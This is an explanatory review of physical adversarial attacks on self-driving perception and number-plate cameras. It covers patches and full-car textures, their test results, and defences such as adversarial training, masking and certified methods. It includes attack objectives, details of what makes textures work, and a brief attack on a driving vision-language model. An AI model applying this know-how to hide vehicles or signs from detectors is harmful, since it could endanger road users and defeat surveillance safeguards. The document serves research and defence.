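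The simulated car now failed to stop at the sign in many runs. With YOLOv5, it failed to stop in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. With YOLOv3, it failed in 40% of runs at 25 mph and 100% at 30 mph, and with YOLOv2 it failed in every run at 25 mph. The average of these six figures is 72%, compared with 0% for the original attacks. The 10% figure comes from a version with an additional smoothness term. Without that term, the car always stopped in the YOLOv5 runs at 25 mph.

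Violations increase with speed because a faster car has to start braking further away, where the patterns work better. Both changes were necessary. The new size distribution alone produced violations in 20% of runs on average, and the restricted range alone in 28%.

### Braking, pedestrians and the limits of the simulation

The original attacks failed partly because the simulated car could brake hard. A car travelling at speed v with a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 35 mph, the stopping distance is 20 m at 6 m/s², the rate that matches the braking distances above, but 36 m at 3.4 m/s².

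Wang and colleagues tested both braking rates at 35 mph with the original FTE attack on YOLOv5. The car never ran the stop sign when it braked hard, but when it braked gently it ran the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. FTE hid the sign in every frame beyond 35 m, so a car that needed 36 m to stop did not detect it in time. A planner that can brake harder when it detects a sign late would avoid some of these violations. SysAdv caused violations in about 98% of trials across the three tracker settings and two braking rates.

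The group also tested an earlier adversarial T-shirt, adding its pattern digitally to videos of a pedestrian. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average with the original attack and in 82% with SysAdv. At 35 mph with YOLOv5, the figures were 60% and 90%. The results include no pedestrian in plain clothes, so some of these collisions may be due to the detector's ordinary limits. Still, the finding that attacks on the detector had no effect on driving holds only for stop signs, and only under some settings.

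A late stop can also be dangerous, even if it doesn't count as a violation. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) altered a stop sign's texture in CARLA and found that this could delay automatic braking.

Wang and colleagues had full access to the detectors when computing the patterns, and they left tests on commercial systems for future work. Some commercial cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it, which would make the sign harder to hide. The signs were also flat and seen from a narrow range of angles, so the results provide little evidence of how well a texture on a car's curved body would hide the car as another vehicle approached.

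### Textured vehicles in traffic

Few, if any, studies published by October 2026 put a textured vehicle in a closed-loop test, where the self-driving car's braking and steering change what its camera records next. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) includes a full-size Audi with a printed texture, but it measures the accuracy of 3D detection and of the overhead map, not how a car would drive.

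Wang and colleagues' reasoning about distance also applies to vehicles, where the attacker's task is harder. A van is much larger than a stop sign, so a detector can find it from further away. If a detector finds a plain van at 60 m, a texture has to hide the van from there to the braking point at 15 m. At 30 mph, the self-driving car covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, or 34 frames at 10 frames a second. This difficulty does not arise when the car follows the textured vehicle at a steady distance.

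Tests with moving cameras suggest that current textures would be less effective as a vehicle approaches. In *ALLUDE*, the RAUCA texture lowered the average precision of the detector DETR to 0.00 in all the simulated weather conditions, but average precision was 0.46 when the camera moved along set paths. Every texture in the comparison was much less effective with the moving camera. The average does not show whether the remaining misses were scattered or came in one long run, which could make a tracker stop following the car.

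*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect on driving. Its texture makes a parked or slower car appear to be pulling out, rather than hiding it, by shifting the car's detected 3D box a little further towards the lane in each frame. The self-driving car then brakes. Most attacks are designed to have the same effect from every angle, but this one relies on the texture looking different as the self-driving car passes.

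The search looks for a texture that maximises

Σ d_k − λ · Σ (d_k+1 − d_k − s)²

Here d_k is how far the box moves towards the lane in frame k, s is the desired increase from one frame to the next, and λ is the weight of the penalty for uneven increases. With s = 0.2 m, shifts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m incur no penalty. Shifts of 0.6, 0 and 0.6 m have the same total but look like detection noise, which a tracker would partly smooth out. Other terms keep the box's size, heading and confidence close to normal, so that the detector still detects the car.

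The group added the textures to recorded scenes from nuScenes and fed the output of three camera-only detectors into two combinations of tracker, predictor and planner. In the main tests, on scenes not used in the search, the box moved by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m in three successive frames. The planner braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55% of cases with one combination and 62% with the other. The study's headline figure of 87.5% represents seven successes in eight scenes of one type, all of which had been used in the search.

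The intended illusion may not account for all of this braking. When the researchers removed the term that rewards moving the box, the box moved by only 0.12 m in the last frame, but the planner still braked hard in 16% and 23% of cases. The main results don't include a plain or randomly painted car for comparison, so they don't show how often the planner would brake without the adversarial texture. The researchers also chose scenes in which the other car was close to the planned path and the viewing angle changed a lot, so the braking rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

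The textures barely transferred between detectors. In the last frame, a texture moved the box by 0.43 to 0.68 m on the detector it was computed on, but by at most 0.13 m on a different one. An attacker would therefore need to know which detector the passing car uses. The test also was not closed-loop, because the pictures came from a recording and stayed the same whether or not the planner braked. In a real encounter, braking would change the viewing angle on which the illusion depends.

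### Driving models without a separate detector

End-to-end driving models use a neural network to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands, without passing a list of bounding boxes to a separate planner. Researchers therefore have to judge an attack by what the car does.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested flat patches placed in the car's path against three published driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in closed-loop CARLA simulations. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. TCP stopped in each of three repeated trials, and a patch of random noise had no effect on it.

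Patches designed to steer the car off course failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they changed the network's predicted path. Both programs override the network when its path points too far from the next GPS target, and the steering controller can dampen sudden changes. When Wong and colleagues replaced TCP's predicted direction with a constant left turn, the car still stayed in its lane. The steering patch worked on TCP only after they switched off its GPS rules, and it failed on NEAT even with those rules off.

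A rule based on the route can correct steering because the program can compare the car's path with the planned one. Needless stops are harder to detect this way. The tests favoured the attacker because the researchers allowed full access to the networks and turned off the effect of the simulator's lighting on the patches. They tested stopping on only one stretch of road.

Scores from such tests can be higher for more dangerous outcomes, so safety studies have to report collisions separately. *AD²* (2026), which also tests attacks on end-to-end models in CARLA, uses a standard score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence, which is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that a patch stops halfway scores 0.5, while one that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route scores 0.6.

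In *Off the Rails* (2026), simulated printed patches raised the collision rate of the planner DiffusionDrive from 16.7% to 33.3% on one driving log. Another planner's rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. These figures are all multiples of one twelfth, so the log may contain only 12 test cases, in which case each planner had two more collisions with the patches. In a larger test, the share of cases in which DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The study used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in recorded traffic, so the planner's choices do not affect later images.

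Results from recordings can differ from those in closed-loop tests. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained planners on dangerous traffic scenes. Retraining on one set of scenes gave the planner DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate in replayed traffic, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, slightly higher than the 37.5% before retraining.

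An attacker can also disrupt these models without any texture, by driving a car that cuts in or brakes suddenly. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), the closed-loop performance of two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, fell notably when other cars did this.

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed a texture for a whole car to attack one such model, Dolphins. They searched for a texture that makes the network's internal response to the car as different as possible from its response to the plain car, because an answer of many words has no single class score to lower.

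With this texture, Dolphins gave wrong answers to 78% of planning questions, compared with 14% to 36% for four earlier physical attacks and 0% for a random texture. It was wrong on only 28% of questions about what was in the scene, so a model can describe a scene correctly and still recommend the wrong action. The test scored only the text answers, and no real or simulated car acted on them.

Vision-language-action models output a path as well as text. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked such models in closed-loop tests, and successful attacks added about three to four collisions. Some of the simulated cars often left the road even without an attack, so it was hard to tell how much the attacks contributed to these departures.

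## 2018–2026: tests on scale models, full-size vehicles and commercial systems

Most physical tests of full-coverage textures have used model cars, because wrapping a real car is expensive, while a 1:10 model has a hundredth of the surface area and fits on a desk. These tests confirm that a printed texture can hide a car from a detector in many photographs. They are a poor guide to which texture works best, because a change in lighting can affect the score more than a change in method.

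### Three tests on model cars

The developers of FCA, ACTIVE and R-PGA each photographed a model car with and without their texture.

| | FCA | ACTIVE | R-PGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Toy car | Two 3D-printed Tesla Model 3s, 1:10 | Audi Q5 model, 1:24 |
| Photographs per texture | 144 | 240 | About 1,200 |
| Directions | 8 | 8 | Full circle |
| Distance | Short, medium and long | 5 to 12.5 m | 20 to 50 cm |
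| Camera elevation | Not stated | 0° to 30° | 30° and 60° |
| Conditions | Three surroundings | Five locations | Three light levels |
| Compared with | Plain car, three other textures | Plain car | Plain car, five other textures |

None of the ACTIVE, RAUCA and TACO studies used a full-size vehicle. ACTIVE used printed scale models of Teslas, as the same group's DTA study had, and Zhou and colleagues also tested RAUCA on scale models. TACO's near-zero score for a truck came from rendered images.

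Citing limited funds, Wang, Jiang and colleagues printed the FCA texture on an office laser printer, cut out the pieces and stuck them on the toy car. They photographed it with a phone and measured the share of pictures in which each detector correctly found the car with an IoU of at least 0.5. They did the same for CAMOU and two versions of the attention method.

| Detector | Plain | CAMOU | Attention method, part of body | Attention method, whole body | FCA |
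|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 94% | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | 44% | 65% | 43% | 24% |
| SSD | 78% | 41% | 52% | 44% | 29% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97% | 53% | 68% | 46% | 29% |

FCA had the strongest effect on all four detectors, none of which the group had used to compute it. But CAMOU, a small repeated pattern from 2019, achieved between 64% and 80% of FCA's reduction. The test did not include a randomly coloured car, so some of both effects may come from conspicuous paint in general. The FCA figures for SSD and Faster R-CNN are swapped in the study's text, and the table above follows the study's results table.

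The methods ranked differently on the toy car than in simulation. In simulation, YOLOv5 found the car in 74% of pictures with CAMOU and 61% with the whole-body attention texture, so the attention texture looked stronger. On the toy car, it found 72% with CAMOU and 94% with the attention texture. A texture that works better than another in simulation can therefore work worse when printed. The comparison is not fully equivalent, though, because the group took the simulated CAMOU figure from the earlier study of the attention method, which used the same test pictures and detectors.

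ACTIVE had the largest effect of any texture on its developers' own model. Suryanto placed two printed Teslas, one plain and one wrapped, in five real locations and photographed them with an iPhone. The search for the texture had used only YOLOv3.

| Detector | AP@0.5, plain | AP@0.5, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| YOLOX-L | 0.96 | 0.40 |
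| YOLOv7 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

All ten AP scores are within 0.02 percentage points of a whole number of photographs out of 240, so each is probably the share of photographs in which the detector found the car. AP equals that share when a detector makes no false detections. If so, YOLOv3 found the wrapped Tesla in 21 photographs and YOLOv7 found it in 117. An attacker who computed the texture on YOLOv3 and used it against a car running YOLOv7 would have failed about half the time.

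In the physical test, Suryanto left out the random mosaic and the simple camouflage used as controls in simulation. The simple camouflage had roughly half of ACTIVE's effect in simulation, and the physical test does not show whether the same is true for a printed car.

### Light and competitors' reruns

Lou and colleagues ran the largest of the three tests and the only one that varied the lighting systematically. They printed R-PGA and five competing textures as stickers, applied them to the 1:24 Audi, and ran YOLOv3 on the photographs. The values are AP@0.5.

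| Texture | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DTA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| GRAC | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gradient calibration | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

In normal light, the best four textures are within six percentage points of each other, and gradient calibration performs slightly better than ACTIVE. But in low light, the AP for gradient calibration rises to 0.82, close to that of a plain car, while the AP for ACTIVE reaches only 0.40.

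GRAC also lost most of its effect in low light, even though it models light during the search. All six textures worked worst in low light, whereas Duan and colleagues found in simulation that most attacks worked better in the dark.

Lou and colleagues name RAUCA-E2E as the best competitor and put R-PGA's lead at 6.12 percentage points. But their table shows that ACTIVE did better than RAUCA-E2E, with a lower average (0.328 against 0.345), which reduces R-PGA's lead over the best competitor to 4.4 points. That margin is small given that R-PGA's developers printed and applied the competing textures themselves.

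On YOLOv3, ACTIVE scored 0.09 in its developers' test and 0.33 in Lou and colleagues' rerun. Camera height doesn't explain the gap. In simulation, ACTIVE worked far better from high above than from the side, so the rerun's views at 30° and 60° should have favoured it. The difference must come from something else, such as the car, the print, the light or how each group prepared the texture. Suryanto also chose the texture with the lowest YOLOv3 score for the printed Tesla, which is reasonable for a demonstration but gives a best-case result.

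DTA did even worse, lowering AP only from 0.91 to 0.83 on the model Audi, although it had lowered YOLOv3's AP from 0.53 to 0.35 in the same group's simulated test. It is unclear from these figures whether DTA is a weak attack when printed or was less effective because it had been moved to another car.

The number of photographs also makes the results seem more precise than they are. Each group tested one printed copy of each texture on one car. If a sticker was slightly too dark or in the wrong place, the fault appears in all 1,200 pictures, and taking more would not reveal it. Testing several prints of the same texture, applied by different people, would show how much the result depends on workmanship, but none of the three tests included this.

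### What a model car leaves out

A 1:24 model at 50 cm looks as large on camera as a real car at 12 m, so R-PGA's distances correspond to 4.8 to 12 m at full size. Suryanto gives ACTIVE's distances as 5 to 12.5 m. These are probably also full-size equivalents, since a 1:10 model 12.5 m away would look like a real car at 125 m. If so, every photograph in both tests corresponds to a view from inside the 15 m braking distance at 30 mph. Neither test shows whether the texture would still work at the distance where a moving car must detect an obstacle in time to stop.

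R-PGA's camera was also much too high to represent traffic. At full size, an elevation of 30° is equivalent to a camera 2.4 to 6 m above the car, and 60° to one 4.2 to 10.4 m above it. ACTIVE's test is more relevant to traffic in this respect, because half of its pictures were taken from elevations below 15°.

A sticker that sits 2 mm out of place on a 1:24 model corresponds to a sheet of vinyl nearly 5 cm out of place on a real car. A professional fitter can place vinyl more accurately than that, so in this respect the model is harder for the attacker. Other differences favour the attacker. A model photographed from 50 cm has no rain, haze or road dirt between it and the lens, and the camera doesn't shake or blur the picture as it would in a moving car. The surroundings may not look like a road, which removes some of the evidence a detector normally uses to recognise a car.

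Tests on full-size vehicles are rarer than tests on scale models and measure different things. The 2026 study with a full-size Audi measured the accuracy of 3D boxes and maps. Ma and colleagues tested patches on a real car, but the patches were flat and only had to work when the car was viewed from behind. Neither study gives full-size results comparable to the scale-model figures for FCA, ACTIVE and R-PGA, so their drop in effectiveness from model to real car remains unmeasured.

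### How quickly a printed patch stops working

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how much the success of one printed pattern depends on the camera's position. They studied flat patches, not full-coverage textures, but used many more controlled views than the vehicle studies did.

In one study, researchers attached printed patches to seven objects: three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed each scene from an average of about 305 positions. An attack counted as successful if an image classifier output the particular wrong label that the patch was designed to produce. The overall success rate was 45%, with rates ranging from almost zero to 67%.

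The researchers also tried to predict these results in two ways. The common method distorts the flat patch to match the viewing angle and pastes it over a picture of the object. *AdvScene* instead uses Gaussian splatting to build a 3D model of the scene from photographs, and fixes the patch to the object's surface in that model.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Predicted by pasting | Predicted by *AdvScene* |
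|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |

In the third row, for pictures taken close up and from the side, pasting predicted a 60% success rate, but the real patch succeeded in 0.2%. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting keeps too much of the pattern's frontal appearance, which a real patch loses when the camera moves around it. Many early attacks relied on similar digital tests.

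The sixth row is harder to explain, because the patches worked well from the side at 1 to 3 m. The seven objects may not be evenly spread over the groups, so differences between objects could look like an effect of distance.

The program adds the patch to the reconstructed scene using a single picture of the object with the patch on it. It recolours the blobs on the object's surface and adds new ones to reproduce the pattern's fine detail. One picture doesn't show how far away the new blobs should be, because a patch floating in front of a sign would look the same from that position as one attached to it. The program therefore fits a flat plane to the front of the object, starts the new blobs there and limits how far they can move. It also checks the rest of the scene from other viewpoints and penalises any changes there.

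Yuan and Zhang report that *AdvScene* agrees with the real photographs to 99.3%. That figure comes from comparing the two overall averages, 45.96% and 45.26%, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Only one of the eight groups reaches that level of agreement. Beyond 3 m, the method predicted success in 42% and 35% of pictures, but the true figures were 25% and 20%.

### From objects to driving scenes

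The researchers rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 scenes. Fifty-nine scenes came from CO3D, a collection of videos that circle an object, and 28 came from driving recordings published by Waymo, the robotaxi company. The patch covered 20% of the object. In the driving scenes, it was meant to make the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR miss a traffic sign.

They reported the attack gain for these tests:

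attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

This subtraction removes a problem that affects many older results. For example, the stop-sign stickers filmed for the 2023 driving tests have an attack gain of only 4.8 percentage points against YOLOv2.

In the object scenes, most patches worked best near the view used to compute them and became less effective as the camera moved sideways, up or back. Tilting the camera had less effect because it rotates the image but leaves the patch just as large and visible. In the driving scenes, the patches' effectiveness fell faster and unevenly. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way gives a more direct view of the patch, while moving it the other way hides it. The two detectors also failed in different places along the same path.

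These driving results are uncertain because the comparison with real photographs used an image classifier, and agreement was worst beyond 3 m, the range at which a car's camera captures nearly every road sign. If *AdvScene* overestimates success at that range on the road, as it did in the test, the real gain would be smaller than the rendered one.

Across the same views, printed patches computed without EOT almost never worked away from the original one. EOT made patches work over a much wider range of views, and nearly all of the improvement across viewing angles came from simulating changes of shape, size and perspective. Simulating only blur and camera noise had almost no effect. Restricting the patch to printable colours made little difference, and smoothing it helped only slightly. Larger patches succeeded more often but failed at the same steep angles as small ones.

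A full-coverage texture should suffer less from steep angles, but distance affects it just as much, and each panel still appears to shrink and distort as the view changes. Nobody has published a comparable map of success and failure for a whole car on a real street.

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) photographed printed patches in uncontrolled settings for *APRICOT*, a collection of test images, and found it "highly challenging" to keep the patches working there. Some still produced the intended false detections, mostly when the attacker had full access to the detector but sometimes without it. For *REAP*, another collection, Hingun (2023) digitally added patches to photographs of more than 14,000 real traffic signs, matching the angle and light of each sign. The results suggested that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had believed, and that success in simpler digital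 tests doesn't predict success under realistic conditions.

### Commercial sign recognition and memory

Car makers keep their detectors secret, unlike research detectors, which are public. In 2018, Chen and colleagues doubted that a real driving system would resemble the detectors they had attacked. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published sign attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but most did not carry over to others. The overall success rate was therefore much lower than the original papers suggest.

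They found that one likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. A tracker like the one in Apollo drops an object after a few missed frames, but these systems do not, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent every recognition as the car approaches.

Storing detected signs in memory makes them much harder to hide with a patch. At 30 mph, a car's camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 67 frames as the car moves from 45 m to 15 m from a sign. If a patch hides the sign in 90% of frames, independently, and the system stores a sign after a single detection, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9⁶⁷, or less than one in a thousand. The patch would have to hide the sign in about 99% of frames to have an even chance of success. The attacker's chances improve if misses come in long runs or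 if the system waits for several detections before storing a sign.

A car's memory of detected signs helps an attacker who wants to create a false one. A single convincing detection may be enough, because the car then retains the false sign.

Remembering where an object was last detected helps less with vehicles than with signs. A sign does not move, so the system can calculate its position relative to the car as the car moves. It can do the same for a parked van, but a van in traffic may have turned off or changed lanes since the last detection. A system that relied on the van's old position for long would brake when the road ahead was clear.

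### A wrapped Toyota and a roadside camera

The best-known recent test of a fully wrapped car involved a number-plate camera rather than an automated vehicle. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, presented his noRecognition project at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas. With the car channel Donut Media, he had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his computed patterns and driven it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras read number plates for police and other customers. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, as TechSpot reports. The pattern is meant to keep the software from recognising the car, although the camera still films it.

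Donut Media's film of the test shows a less clear success, according to Carscoops (2026). The camera identified the plain Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the body, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had wrapped the windows as well. Carscoops adds that Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat, though the test didn't isolate either.

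The result fits the simulated tests of CAMOU and gradient calibration, which suggested that windows, tyres and other unpainted parts help a detector find a car. Covering the glass makes the car undrivable in ordinary traffic, but this would not matter if the car were meant to stay parked.

The film includes no control for the final step. A Yaris with plain white sheets over its windows, or one wrapped in random colours, might also have gone undetected by the camera, in which case the computed pattern added little.

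Swearingen claims much more than the film shows. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an Israeli news report, describes a program that learned by trial and error over more than 31 million tests in a year. That is about one test a second, so nearly all of them must have been automatic tests on digital images. By his account, the program fooled all 11 open-source recognition algorithms he tried, including some similar to those in number-plate readers. He keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers can't train their software on them, but this also prevents anyone else from checking them. He also has a commercial interest, since Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions a Kickstarter campaign that shows a T-shirt with the patterns.

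The camera was also an easier target than a car's detector would be. Swearingen says that it saves a picture only if its confidence score for a vehicle is at least 75%. If that is right, the wrap had to lower the score from just over 90% to just under 75%, a drop of about 15 percentage points. To hide the car from a driving system with a 50% threshold, the wrap would have had to lower the score by about 40 points. A passing car is also in front of a roadside camera only briefly, whereas an automated car that approaches or follows another one has many more chances to detect it and may have lidar.

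The Yaris test was a staged demonstration with a willing driver, and the other tests were research. None of them is evidence that anyone has used an adversarial texture to harm people in an automated vehicle.

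## 2018–2026: defences and what vehicle safety rules require

Most defences against physical attacks assume an adversarial patch that covers only part of the object. Researchers have rarely tested defences against textures that cover nearly all of it. The most informative tests use people in clothes printed all over with adversarial patterns, rather than cars. In those tests, training the detector on attacked images preserved some accuracy, while methods that mask suspicious areas failed. None of the main vehicle safety rules prescribes a test with adversarial textures.

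A defence's score depends heavily on whether the attacker could adapt to it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, computed a pattern against an undefended Faster R-CNN and printed it on a shirt and trousers. The clothes hid the wearer from that detector in 96% of pictures, but in only 5% when the detector was a version trained on attacked images. When the group computed a new pattern against this second version, the rate rose to 77%.

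### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for the network values θ that minimise

E_x[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is the list of correct boxes, f_θ is the detector and L is its error. The inner step searches for the change δ, within a set limit, that raises the error most. The outer step adjusts the detector to lower its error on the changed image.

The limit on δ is difficult to choose. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that training on small patches alone gave almost no protection against adversarial textures, with an AP@0.5 of 0.02 or less. Larger patches didn't solve the problem. In one comparison, doubling the patch's side length lowered AP under a texture attack from 0.51 to 0.25. The group suspects that large patches leave too little of the object intact for the network to learn from.

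PBCAT combines two kinds of change. It places a patch at a random spot on about half of the objects, divides the patch into 64 squares and alters only the half with the largest gradients. It also changes every pixel in the picture by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, which affects the whole object but leaves it recognisable.

The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 for detecting people. The attacker had full access to each trained network. One texture repeats a tile, and the other must resemble ordinary camouflage.

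| Training | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, patch | Rendered person, no attack | Repeated texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small changes to every pixel | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| PBCAT | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

PBCAT reduced AP on ordinary photographs by less than one percentage point. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the method in the middle row. The trained detector needs no extra step when it runs, so the defence would not slow detection in a car.

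The protection varied with the detector's design. FCOS had an average precision of 0.55 under the repeated texture and 0.26 under the camouflage texture, while DN-DETR, a transformer, had 0.17 and 0.57. The group left out the YOLO family because the method starts from an adversarially trained network, and none was available for YOLO.

A less restricted texture might also lower AP further. Zhang and colleagues attacked the method in the middle row with a texture they could change pixel by pixel, and the method's AP fell to 0.06. They did not test PBCAT, but PBCAT's figures also come from textures that had to repeat or look like camouflage.

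Most defences in the clothing study worked better as the wearer moved away from the camera, but adversarial training did not. The researchers attribute this to its weaker detection of small objects. This matters for driving because a car needs to detect an obstacle while it is still far away and looks small.

### Finding and masking the pattern

Masking defences look for suspicious areas and blank them out or smooth them before the picture reaches the detector. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi looks for areas where pixel values are unusually unpredictable (high entropy). SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to find patches.

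These methods can work well on patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Without a defence, AP@0.5 for people averaged 0.31 across 11 detectors. The best three defences (NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard) raised it to about 0.76.

PAD, one of the three defences, is too slow for driving. It took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 400 m. In photographs of printed patches, it also tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them from the image.

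Most of the 94,000 images came from attacks designed without accounting for the defence. When Zheng and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defences, they bypassed SAC easily and got past LGS with smoother patches. PAD held up better, probably because its large segmentation network makes it hard to compute a useful gradient. Jedi also held up to some extent, since low-entropy patches tend to be weaker attacks.

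Larger patches were easier for the defences to find, but the detector did worse after the defences removed them. This is the central problem in defending against a full-coverage texture. If a program masks a textured van perfectly, only the windows, tyres, lights and shadow remain, so the detector has even less evidence of a van than before.

Zhang and colleagues tested FNC, a related defence that limits unusually strong responses inside the network, against patches of different sizes. When the attacker adapted to the defence, FNC kept AP above 0.53 for patches whose side was a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. When the side was three tenths of the diagonal, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one. Scaled the same way to the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, those patches would be squares of about 47 cm and 70 cm, covering 8% and 18% of the rear.

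The group then tested nine defences against full clothing. The first two columns of the table give Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 for a rendered person. The last column gives the share of pictures in which the detector missed a real person wearing one printed outfit, whose pattern was computed using the undefended network, the adversarially trained network and the network with FNC together.

| Defence | AP, random pattern | AP, adversarial pattern | Printed outfit, person missed |
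|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.00 | 96% |
| SAC | 0.48 | 0.00 | 96% |
| NAPGuard | 0.87 | 0.00 | 96% |
| Jedi | 0.89 | 0.05 | 88% |
| LGS | 0.89 | 0.01 | 83% |
| FNC | 0.89 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Adversarial training | 0.94 | 0.06 | 65% |

In the second column, the attacker adapted only to FNC and adversarial training. The masking methods failed against a pattern that was not adapted to them. SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence for all four printed outfits in the study, which suggests that they found nothing to mask.

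SAC also lowered AP in the rendered pictures, from 0.89 to 0.48 for a person in random colours. A similar filter in a car might hide vehicles with loud advertising wraps from the detector.

Defences are also hard to judge because their rankings can change between rendered pictures and printed clothing. Against the pattern computed on three networks at once, Jedi did best of nine defences in the rendered pictures, with an AP of 0.17, ahead of adversarial training at 0.11, but it ranked fifth with the printed outfit. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT mainly on digital images, on the grounds that printing usually weakens an attack, but a defence can also lose effectiveness outside the renderer.

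### Guarantees for small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within a stated limit can change a particular result, even if the attacker knows the defence. *DetectorGuard* (2021) presents the first such guarantee for detectors against patches that hide objects. According to Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, this defence certified only about 10% of the objects in the COCO dataset against a patch that filled 1% of the picture and lay far from the object.

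ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects, but its ordinary performance was about one percentage point lower. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. Some of these partial pictures contain none of the patch, so the attacker cannot affect what the detector finds there. ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from all the partial pictures with those from the full picture and removes duplicates.

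An object is certified against one patch position if a patch-free half-picture yields a box b with

(τ · |b| − |b \ g|) / |g| > T

Here g is the true box, |b| is the area of b, and |b \ g| is the area of b outside g. The threshold τ controls duplicate removal, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. The condition must hold for every position the patch could take.

Suppose a car fills 180 × 150 pixels (27,000 in total) and a patch covers part of its left third. Blanking out everything up to the end of that third leaves 18,000 pixels of car. If the detector draws a box exactly around the remaining part and τ is 0.6, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.6 × 18,000 / 27,000 = 0.4. Some box in the final output will then cover more than 40% of the car, whatever the patch looks like.

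If the texture covers the car from edge to edge, any half-picture without adversarial pixels also contains no car for the detector to find, so the proof fails. Clear windows do not help, because a half-picture that includes a window also includes painted panels next to it.

Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the whole object because, they argue, even a person could not detect a completely invisible object. That reasoning applies to a board held in front of a car, but not to a painted car, because people can still recognise the car by its outline. The masking method cannot separate that outline from the paint.

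The size limits in these studies can also mislead, because they are measured against the whole picture. The car in the example fills only 1.3% of a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel frame, less than many certified patches, but the guarantee still fails because it depends on how much of the object stays clean.

Certified methods are slow as well. Zheng and colleagues used ObjectSeeker with 30 lines in each direction, which means running the detector on 120 partial images and the original. If each run took 10 milliseconds and the runs were done one after another, one frame would take 1.2 seconds to process, during which a car at 30 mph would travel 16 m. In their test with one patch per person and an attacker who did not adapt to the defence, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's AP from 0.32 to 0.69, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, raised it to 0.87.

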